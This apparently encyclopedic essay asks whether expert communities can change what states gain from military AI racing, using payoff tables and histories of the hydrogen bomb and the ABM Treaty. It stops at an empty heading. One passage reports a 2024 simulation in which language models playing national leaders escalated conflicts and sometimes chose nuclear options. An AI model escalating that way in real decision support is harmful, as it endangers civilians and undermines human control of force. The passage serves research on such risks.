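# Whether expert communities can change state incentives in military AI racing

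## How experts could change what a state gains from racing

In military AI racing, rival states speed up the development or fielding of military artificial intelligence because each fears the other's lead. Some scientists and policy experts have tried to slow it, as earlier generations tried to slow the races in nuclear and biological weapons. Some political scientists think experts can change what a government believes it gains by competing. Others think governments work this out from their own interests and then turn to experts for the details.

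*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), a position paper by two researchers at a US national laboratory, defines military AI broadly as the AI systems that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. One of its examples is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon programme to connect US forces with each other and with those of key allies. The programme uses AI to sort and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster, and its strategy also calls for linking in nuclear command and control. Defence contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Military AI also includes autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.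 A ban on autonomous weapons could leave most of the command software unaffected, so it matters which kind of system an expert is arguing about.

### What makes a group of experts a community

Experts who want to slow a race seldom work alone, and the political scientist Peter Haas gave the groups they form a name with a fairly strict meaning. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim, with authority, to know things that bear on policy there. "Expert community" is a plain equivalent. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

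- principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act at all;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
- notions of validity, meaning standards they have agreed among themselves for weighing evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at those problems in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

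A group worried about military AI might believe, for instance, that a human must answer for every killing and that fast automated systems make accidental escalation more likely. Its members might accept published tests as evidence and work to limit certain weapons.

Haas's definition excludes interest groups and whole professions. AI researchers as a whole are a profession, as economists are in his own example, and only a subgroup with common values and a common programme, such as the Keynesians he mentions, could qualify. Haas thought experts would withdraw from the debate if evidence contradicted their causal beliefs, while a lobby would carry on. Few real groups are likely to meet that standard all the time. He did not require the experts to be right, because he was studying their political influence and accepted that a consensus can be very influential without being true. Nor does the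 definition require a community to favour restraint, that is, not developing, not fielding or limiting a weapon that a state could have. Engineers convinced that faster fielding deters war could also form such a community.

### The payoffs of racing

A state's incentives are what its government believes it gains or loses by racing or holding back, given what its rival may do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, can represent these incentives in a table. In this example, two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

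| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and different gaps between them would change the thresholds calculated below.

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would give them 3 each. Telling the two governments that they would be better off if both stopped does not help, because they already know it.

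Now suppose that experts persuade a government that its own racing will do it harm, *c*, perhaps because its new systems will fail in combat or start a war by accident. Its payoff from racing alone then falls to 4 − *c* and its payoff from racing together falls to 2 − *c*, while its payoffs from restraint do not change.

If *c* is below 1, the government accepts the warning but still races. If *c* is between 1 and 2, racing alone is worth less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so restraint becomes the better reply to a rival that restrains. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, because it is worth more than the 0 from lone restraint. When both governments see the payoffs this way, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to hold back. With *c* at 1.5, for example, mutual restraint gives each side 3, racing alone 2.5,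 mutual racing 0.5 and lone restraint 0. If *c* is above 2, racing against a racing rival is worth less than 0, so restraint is best whatever the rival does.

In the middle band, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back, and let *c* be the loss A expects from racing. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth *p*(4 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − *c*), or 2*p* + 2 − *c*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than 2 − *c*. A government that puts the loss at 1.2 has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back, while one that puts it at 1.8 has to be only a little over 20% sure. Persuading a government that the loss is larger and building its trust in its rival can therefore substitute for each other, but if it puts the loss below 1, even certainty that the rival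 will hold back is not enough.

The experts' prospects look worse if they persuade only one of the two governments. If A puts the cost at 1.5 and B puts it at zero, B races because it still faces a prisoner's dilemma. A foresees this and races too, because racing gives it 0.5 and restraint gives it 0, so the experts have changed A's mind but not its conduct. If they had convinced A that the cost was 2.5, A would hold back whatever B did, and B would race alone and collect 4, its best result. B would then have no reason to copy A's restraint, and anyone in A's government who wanted the programme back would have a strong motive to attack the estimate of *c*. Both governments could also come to believe in a cost of 1.5 without either knowing that the other does, and both would then keep racing because each wrongly fears that the other will race.

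It also matters whose racing causes the harm. If B's weapons threaten A with accidents, B's racing lowers A's payoff by the same amount whether or not A races, so the danger doesn't change which option is better for A. A warning that military AI endangers the world gives a government a reason to hold back only to the extent that its own restraint would reduce the danger.

James Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, objected that simple matrix games like the one in the table assume known payoffs, which leaves out the players' uncertainty about the payoffs and their need to learn them. He also objected to treating cooperation as a yes-or-no matter, since real agreements can be more or less generous to each side and can leave gains unclaimed. Both points apply to military AI racing. A government has to estimate what it would lose by racing,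 and its estimate may rest on guesswork, so outsiders with evidence might be able to change it.

### Four routes of influence

The most direct route is to change what a government believes about the payoffs. Haas wrote that experts can either tell leaders what the state's interest is or point out features of a problem from which leaders can deduce it. Experts can also narrow the choice by declaring some options unworkable. The simulations that Fujimoto and Benz cite are the sort of evidence that could raise *c*. In one of these studies, from 2024, five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers while another model generated the consequences of their moves. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they chose violent or nuclear options. A defence ministry that took these results seriously would expect less benefit from putting such models into its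 command systems, though it might also conclude that it should build better ones.

The payoff of racing alone, like the cost of racing, is open to argument. If leaders came to think that rivals would soon copy any lead, this payoff would fall from 4 towards 2, and once it dropped below 3 the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game even if *c* were zero. At present, however, leaders of great powers often equate AI progress with an arms race and expect those who lag behind to lose their standing, as McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. This expectation matches the table's payoff of zero for lone restraint.

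Experts can also supply verification, which lets one state check that another is keeping to a limit. Verification can increase trust, raising *p*, without changing the stakes. It also shortens the time a state can gain from cheating. Compared with the 3 a year it gets from mutual restraint, a state gains 1 for each year it races undetected and loses 1 for each year of the open race that follows discovery. If its government values later years as much as the present one, the state gains overall only if its cheating stays secret for longer than the open race lasts. Good monitoring could therefore hold two states to restraint even if neither believed that racing was harmful in itself.

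Nuclear arms control offers a model for how experts could help verify limits on military AI. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount how experts developed equipment that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. They find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use, on the hypothesis that it tracks certain risks more closely in military systems than in AI generally. They present this as something for researchers to test, so for now verification is more a research programme than a service that experts can offer a government.

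Experts could also increase domestic political opposition to a programme. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists public campaigns, open letters and submissions to government inquiries among the tools that AI researchers have used. This opposition enters a state's calculation in the same way as *c*, since a government faces it only if it goes ahead. Leaders may drop a weapon they still think excellent because the opposition makes it too much trouble, and they may resume work on it when the opposition fades. McNamara sees a more lasting form of this pressure in the norms against nuclear weapons, and thinks that similar norms could stigmatise unethical uses of AI. But the pressure does not affect all states equally. McNamara observes that authoritarian control gives Russia's government leeway to move resources from elsewhere in society into AI. If a campaign succeeds only in the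 more open of two rival states, the result is the case of the single persuaded government.

Finally, experts can refuse to do the work. Belfield borrows the idea of bargaining power from labour economics, where it means the ability to make the other side worse off if it fails to agree. AI specialists have this power when employers depend on them and cannot easily replace them. He also describes the specialists as veto players, actors whose consent is needed to change the status quo. Even if a government wants AI for its armed forces and a company's management is willing, the project still needs engineers. Unlike the other routes, refusal does not depend on persuading anyone in government, which perhaps makes it the quickest.

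A refusal to work by AI workers has limits. Its force depends on how scarce they are, and the estimates of the world's AI talent that Belfield collected ran from about 22,400 people to 300,000, too wide a range to show how scarce they were. He expected the supply to grow, which would weaken the workers' position unless demand grew at least as fast. A refusal also slows only the employer's own country. If engineers in country A stop work and engineers in country B do not, A restrains itself alone without having decided to, and its government will look for other engineers.

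### When governments are likely to listen

The routes describe what experts might do, and a separate body of research asks when it works. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, gathered the findings into a table, from which Belfield drew five conditions. Experts are more likely to persuade when:

1. the issue is uncertain and politically salient;
2. they have access to decision-makers, and understand what those people and the other actors involved want;
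3. the field has what the literature calls policy field coherence, meaning that respected quantitative data exist, the issue involves technical systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions;
4. they try to influence an early or technocratic phase of policy;
5. they are credible, and their coalition is more cohesive and surer of its aims than its competitors.

Belfield judged in 2020 that most of these favoured the AI community. The list may fit military AI less well, because Cross drew it from other people's studies, mostly of environmental, economic and European Union policy, and a government may guard its weapons programmes more closely than its environmental rules. Belfield's version also differs from Cross's on one item. In Cross's table, experts have an advantage on issues about natural systems, such as the environment, over issues about social ones, while Belfield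 writes of technical systems. Military AI is a technical matter, but the results of using it depend on how soldiers and rival governments behave, and it is not clear that experts have the same authority on that.

The conditions can also conflict. Uncertainty about a new weapon is greatest before anyone has used it, which is also when data are scarcest. Belfield notes that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had no figures on humanitarian harm and would have none until some state deployed them. Advice to hold back also fits poorly with existing norms, because it goes against much of what defence ministries exist to do.

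Cross emphasizes the cohesion of an expert community most. Professionals who know each other well and have trained in the same standards can settle their differences in private and present a shared position, which outsiders tend to find more credible. On this view a community can be strong or weak, whereas earlier writers had mostly asked whether one existed. Cross also expects governments to consult security experts more when threats suddenly increase. That may be true, but a frightened government could well want advice on how to race faster.

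### The case for influence and the case against

Matthijs Maas's *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) is among the more hopeful papers. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, Maas argues that organised communities of experts can catalyse arms control, the agreed or reciprocal limiting of weapons. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, had already credited an American expert community with a key role in creating the practice of nuclear arms control. Maas adds that norms can slow the spread of weapons once institutions adopt them. He also expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", which would make assurances of meaningful human control largely inadequate. A government that believed this would have its own reason to put *c* higher. However, the claim that experts can catalyse arms control leaves open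 how much the governments concerned were already inclined to agree.

Fujimoto and Benz go further and ask AI researchers to take a leading role. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, that its diplomats and inspectors are unprepared for AI, and that only people who understand the models can supply the missing tools. They acknowledge that arms control may not work, and that the time for formal limits on AI may not have come. In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting caps. They see the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, as a sign of how unwilling governments are to be transparent. Their paper makes a good case that AI researchers are needed, but it offers much less explanation of why a government intent on racing would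 listen to them.

Realists would say that experts will not change what a state gains from racing. Realism is the school of international relations that explains what states do by their pursuit of power and security in a world without a common government. In the realist view, a government's aims determine which experts gain influence. A government that already wants restraint, because it is behind or short of money, promotes experts who recommend it, and one that wants to race finds others. Haas reported that one body of political writing expects leaders to defer to technical advice only when it serves goals they already have, and he granted that experts can be useful for spreading the blame if a policy fails. He added that politics tends to decide when experts split into factions. Cross records a related criticism from Ronald Krebs, who asked whether experts merely reflect their own country's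 culture and strategic interests.

The sceptics have an additional argument in the case of AI. McNamara thinks AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were, and that the money involved might compromise some of them. A government choosing among AI experts can therefore find plenty whose employers would profit from a race.

The realist account assumes that a government knows its interests and can recognise the advice that serves them. Haas answers that after a shock, or when faced with an unfamiliar technology, a government may not know which course is in its own political interest, let alone the nation's. Leaders who call in experts for tactical reasons may then see them move policy in a direction the leaders had not intended, and the authority delegated to experts in a crisis may outlast it. This is plausible for military AI, where the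 payoffs are so hard to estimate. But Haas also conceded that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert preferences. One study in his own collection, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, led him to conclude that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from "the political whirl", and competition between great powers over weapons is about as political as an issue can be.

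Sebenius concedes more but raises a different objection. He regards an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" whose main interest is to grow until it can get its policy adopted. Such people can change the perceived zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that each side would prefer to no deal. But they exert their influence through bargaining, and he complains that the literature on expert communities has practically no theory of bargaining. An outcome credited to an idea may owe a great deal to what each side traded and to how badly it would have fared without an agreement. Sebenius accepts that beliefs matter in a negotiation, but he objects to accounts that separate knowledge from power and then credit the result to knowledge.

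### How to tell whether experts mattered

Realists and their opponents often both expect to see a respected expert advising the leader and a policy that matches the expert's advice. The match proves little about the expert's influence, since a government that picks advisers who already agree with it will produce the same match. Haas recommended a slower procedure, in which the researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs, traces what they did, shows that they influenced decision-makers at particular moments, and looks for credible outcomes that this influence ruled out. The researcher then considers other explanations of the decision and compares the case with countries where no such community was active and with the years before and after.

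For a weapons race, that procedure comes down to three questions.

Experts have influenced the race only if they led a government to cancel, delay or limit something, or to accept a rule it had been resisting. A conference or a widely signed letter is evidence only of activity.

How much the experts influenced a decision depends on what would have happened without them. The best rival explanation might be that the weapon was expensive, that the armed forces did not much want it, or that the other side offered a good trade. If that explanation accounts for the timing and content of the decision on its own, the experts contributed little. The case for their influence is stronger if leaders were undecided or opposed beforehand and later gave reasons they could only have got from the experts.

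If experts change one government's beliefs about racing but not its rival's, that government will still race unless it now believes restraint is best whatever the rival does. Evidence from one government can show that experts changed its decision. Showing that they changed the race also requires evidence from the rival government that it acted on what it learned from experts, its own or the other side's, rather than for separate reasons.

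## The atomic scientists and the hydrogen bomb, 1939 to 1950

In October 1949 the US government's most senior panel of nuclear advisers recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Harry Truman decided to go ahead with the bomb. Physicists had by then been advising presidents about nuclear weapons for ten years, and they had been more successful at first, when they recommended starting work on them.

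### A warning that Germany might be ahead

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had written with Leo Szilard, a physicist and fellow refugee from Germany. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reproduces the text in *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein and Szilard told Roosevelt that a large mass of uranium could probably sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits sets off others. They thought it much less certain that this could lead to bombs, and said a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. They had little evidence of a German programme. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where researchers were repeating some of the American work. They asked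 Roosevelt to appoint a go-between who could keep officials informed, look for uranium ore and raise money for experiments.

The economist Alexander Sachs handed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt on 11 October 1939, after the outbreak of war had delayed him. The letter got a response from a government that had no policy on atomic weapons by pointing out that Germany might be ahead. Roosevelt's uranium committee began with only about $6,000, and the large programme came only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practicable. The National Archives, in *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, therefore gives the letter slightly too much credit for launching what became the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Germany never came close to a bomb, and Einstein later said that he would not have lifted a finger had he known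 this.

### The Franck Report's forecast

Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended the fear that had driven many of the scientists. The next month, seven of them at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government a report on what would happen after the war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) considered and rejected three ways the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. Monopolizing the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union was too large to have none. Building more and better bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack, and an enemy who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first.

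The Franck Report predicted that the nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Hiroshima, so the estimate of three or four years was about right.

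Franck and his colleagues believed that every great power would dread nuclear war, and that only a lack of mutual trust prevented an agreement. In the terms used earlier, they thought governments were in an assurance game. They therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan, which would make it hard for the United States to ask for trust afterwards. Instead, they proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They also thought an agreement would need real controls, such as rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound of it, since no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures.

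The report also advised that if the government didn't believe in international agreement and thought a race was inevitable, the United States should delay the start for as long as possible and use the time to extend its lead. This advice may have been intended to persuade readers who cared only about American advantage, but it accepted the race and disputed only its timing.

Neither argument prevailed. On 16 June four physicists advising the government, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, reported that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore cite scientists at least as eminent as those who objected. The government's advisory committee on the bomb again supported using it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

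### A plan to take the dangerous work away from governments

The scientists came closer to shaping policy in 1946. The United States had publicly committed to seeking international control of atomic energy, and the State Department needed a plan. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer supplied the expertise in physics.

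The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but concluded that inspection alone would not work. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, pointed out that making fuel for power stations involves much the same steps as making explosive for bombs. If governments could own the plants, an inspector would have to prove that a legal factory was serving an illegal purpose. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The work would be too dreary to attract the experts it required, and the inspectors would fall behind the technology they were supposed to police. Each country's suspicion that others were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

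*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The authority would control raw materials, run the production plants and conduct any research on explosives. Governments could do most other research and run the safer kinds of reactor under licence. A nation that wanted bombs would have to seize a plant or mine uranium in secret, and either would be a clear danger signal. The plants and stockpiles would be spread among countries so that no nation could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. It would probably have covered the hydrogen bomb too, because that weapon needs an atomic bomb to ignite it.

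Under the plan, the United States would give up its monopoly in stages. It would not have to stop making bombs at the outset, and its plants and stockpiles would stay where they were during the early years. If the arrangement collapsed in that period, the United States would still be ahead. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures of information might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by up to a year. Washington would therefore have risked little at first, but Moscow would have had to open its mines and territory while its rival still held the bombs.

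Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch made one major change, demanding that punishment of violators be certain and not subject to veto in the Security Council. He presented his version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence, in which states would ban nuclear weapons first and discuss controls later. At the end of December, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

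Baruch bears some of the blame for the failure to reach an agreement. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original plan and rejected Baruch's at once. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. But Soviet evidence suggests that gentler terms would have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an introduction to documents from Stalin's personal files, notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before either plan existed. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

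The background to the documents includes a rare example of a Soviet expert trying to influence policy. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and he then approved a proposal for inspection bodies. Skobeltsyn seems to have improved the Soviet negotiating position, but work on the bomb continued as before.

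In *Struggling with The Bomb*, a critical history of the disarmament movement, Ford (2025) counts the 1946 plan as one of only two occasions when American leaders seem to have seriously considered abolishing nuclear weapons. The scientists influenced what their own government proposed, but nothing comparable happened in Moscow.

### The committee's case against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, so designers could make the explosion as large as they liked. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built US nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort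 to develop the Super.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October with eight of its nine members present. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. Their report also recommended studying how to produce more explosive material and intensifying work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not arguing for restraint in general.

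The committee was fairly encouraging on the technical question. It gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. But it thought that only a full test, not theory, could establish whether a design would work.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority statement saying that the United States should never build the weapon. They objected mainly to its size. It would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, and using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. They feared that it might become a weapon of genocide and that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. They also thought that renouncing it would set an example of limits on total war.

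They also argued that the United States could do without the hydrogen bomb. A Soviet leader who used one would face retaliation from a large stock of atomic bombs, which they considered about as effective. Arithmetic partly supports this. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so the largest Super considered, with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb, would devastate only about as much ground as a hundred atomic bombs on separate targets. If this was right, the United States could hold back alone without disaster, and its worst outcome in the payoff table was not so bad.

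Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate minority statement that condemned the weapon more fiercely, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was more conditional. They wanted the president to announce that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because available instruments would very probably detect a rival's test. The committee also believed that nobody could trust an untested design. Together, these two judgements made a promising basis for verification, because a state could cheat in its laboratories but would have to risk a detectable test to get a weapon it could rely on.

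By the time instruments detected a test, the rival might already have a working device, while the United States would be starting from theory. The minority, like the majority, answered that atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union in the meantime.

### The case for building it

The five commissioners split three to two in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum sent to Truman in November. Sumner Pike, Henry Smyth and Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission, recommended against developing the bomb "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean argued that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, shake Western Europe's confidence and have no good effect on the Kremlin.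 He thought a single weapon able to obliterate Moscow might make Soviet leaders put off a war.

All five commissioners accepted certain technical premises, some of which helped the hydrogen bomb's opponents. They agreed that by 1956 a hydrogen bomb programme might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation, compared with the same effort put into atomic bombs. They also agreed that coastal American cities could be more vulnerable than Soviet ones to a huge bomb delivered by ship. But they accepted that the Soviet Union knew the basic ideas and could probably build the weapon in about the time the United States would need. The advisory committee's majority had thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade.

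Other scientists were campaigning for the bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea since 1942, believed that the Soviet Union would pursue it and the United States could not risk coming second. Lawrence, who directed the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, made the same case in Washington that October. Members of a congressional subcommittee visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and came away enthusiastic about starting a programme immediately, at the highest priority. The commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the project.

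The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told the secretary of defence in November that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. In January they added that the bomb could deter war and that the Soviet Union might see renunciation as weakness. They considered a Soviet monopoly the worst result, so their case did not depend on showing that the bomb would be especially useful. The committee had little hard evidence against this view.

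### Truman's decision and the first tests

Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, now Secretary of State, to advise him. Acheson had helped to produce the 1946 plan, but an aide recalled that Acheson could not see how the United States would persuade an adversary to disarm by example. The three met Truman on 31 January 1950, for about seven minutes by most accounts. One official recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said they could, replied that the United States had no choice. That day he announced that he had directed the commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

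Lilienthal and the bomb's other opponents had already answered Truman's question, agreeing in writing that the Soviet Union could probably keep pace. Their reasons for holding back concerned morality, diplomacy and military need, and Truman could reasonably give his generals and diplomats as much weight as physicists on these matters. Smyth, a physicist himself, admitted to Truman that he was "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field".

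Calculations in 1950 supported the committee's technical doubts, showing that the design it had considered would probably not work. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design, and on 1 November 1952 the United States tested it in the Pacific. The explosion yielded about 10 megatons, several hundred times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, but the device was the size of a small building and could not be used as a weapon. The Soviet Union's first thermonuclear test, on 12 August 1953, used a different and more limited design and yielded about 400 kilotons. The Soviets did not test a bomb comparable to the American type until 22 November 1955.

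### Would Stalin have held back?

The physicist Herbert York worked on the hydrogen bomb and became the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he later judged the committee's opposition basically correct. In *The Advisors* (1976), he worked out what might have happened if Truman had followed its advice. He thought the Soviet programme would probably have moved more slowly without an American one to match. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets went ahead exactly as they did and the United States began in earnest only after their test of August 1953. Even then, York estimated, the United States would have tested a multi-megaton bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union. In the meantime, it would have had a large atomic stockpile, including a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons that it tested in November 1952.

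Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the nuclear programme, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Truman's decision cannot have started the Soviet work, because Sakharov had joined it in 1948, well before that decision.

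Sakharov was a junior physicist at the time and was inferring Stalin's thinking, but his judgement fits what Gromyko said about the atomic bomb and how Stalin acted in 1946. Stalin probably would not have matched American restraint. But he died in March 1953, and nobody can say whether his successors would have been more willing to stop before a test.

York and Sakharov disagree less than they seem to. York argues that the United States could have waited safely even in his worst case, in which the Soviet Union races. If both men were right, the committee's hope of leading by example was mistaken, but its claim about deterrence was sound. However, York knew the Soviet test dates and the successful American design when he wrote. Truman knew neither, and the commissioners had told him that matching a determined Soviet effort would require "vigorous action now". York also leaves out how a temporary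 Soviet lead might have affected the confidence of American allies, which was one of Dean's main concerns.

### Why eminent advisers were not enough

The committee had some of the conditions that help experts persuade. Its members were famous, had a legal role in advising the commission and got their arguments to the president while he was still deciding. But scientists were divided, and a president who wanted the bomb could find distinguished physicists eager to build it. Glenn Seaborg, the ninth committee member, who missed the meeting, had signed the Franck Report, yet he wrote to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. The split extended well beyond the committee. *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, discusses the 1962 book in which the political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted American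 scientists into schools of "control", "finite containment" and "infinite containment".

Secrecy made it harder for the opponents to gain allies. The committee asked the government to declassify enough about the weapon for a public statement, and Lilienthal wanted Truman to explain any decision against the bomb to the country. But the main debate took place among a few officials, and the committee's report stayed secret until 1974. Scientists outside that circle could hardly test the report's claims about deterrence, and voters who might have objected to such a weapon heard little about it before Truman decided.

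The scientists might also have refused to do the work. The commissioners told Truman that an all-out programme needed the scientific community's support and might not get it unless leading scientists agreed with the policy. That gave the opponents some bargaining power, but only for a time. Fermi worked on the bomb's calculations at Los Alamos after Truman's decision. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, had declined to join the project but changed his mind after the Korean War began in June 1950.

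Verification would have had to detect work on a weapon before it was finished. An agreement that let each side see the other's work before a test might have answered the Joint Chiefs' objections, but Stalin had shown no interest in such access, and the Americans could not get it without his consent. The recent Soviet atomic test made the problem worse. Smyth took it as a sign that the Baruch Plan was out of date and that the two governments needed to try again. Dean saw a rival with a growing stockpile and a strong possibility of war, and in the winter of 1949 most of the people Truman listened to agreed with Dean.

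## How American arms control experts shaped the 1972 ABM Treaty

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met in Moscow and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred both countries from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. The treaty reflected an idea that American scientists and strategists had worked on for more than a decade: two nuclear rivals may be safer if each leaves its cities open to the other's missiles. Optimists about expert influence rely on this case more than any other. Adler traces the idea from an American expert community to the US government, then to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. Historians who have since studied the Nixon administration's records think the president signed mainly for other reasons.

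### How defending cities could speed up the race

The experts objected to missile defences, which look like the least aggressive weapons a country could build, because of how a rival would respond. Suppose the United States builds a defence that can stop 300 Soviet warheads, and that stopping a warhead costs three times as much as adding one. The Soviet Union can then restore its threat by adding 300 warheads, at a third of what the Americans spent. American cities would be as exposed as before, but both governments would be poorer and the world would have 300 more warheads.

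The defence could easily leave the United States worse off. Nobody can fully test a missile defence short of nuclear war, so a cautious Soviet planner would assume it works and add 300 warheads to overcome it. If it can really stop only 100, the United States faces 200 more than if it had built nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why the experts thought limiting defences could slow the race in offensive missiles. In the payoff table, a cheap countermeasure lowers the value of racing alone, because a state that builds a defence keeps its advantage only until its rival has added enough missiles.

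The experts also worried that missile defences could encourage a first strike in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise attack could destroy 800 of the other side's missiles on the ground. A defence able to stop 200 warheads would make little difference against a full attack, but it could stop all the retaliation from the 200 surviving missiles. The defence is therefore most useful to the side that shoots first. Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons.

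The argument is much weaker against defences that protect only missile silos, because they make a surprise attack less rewarding by letting more of the victim's missiles survive. The argument also does not rule out a build-up. If extra warheads are cheap, the obvious response to a rival's defence is to build more of them, as the United States did after the Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow. It developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several separately aimed warheads, partly in response to those interceptors.

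### From RAND and Cambridge to the White House

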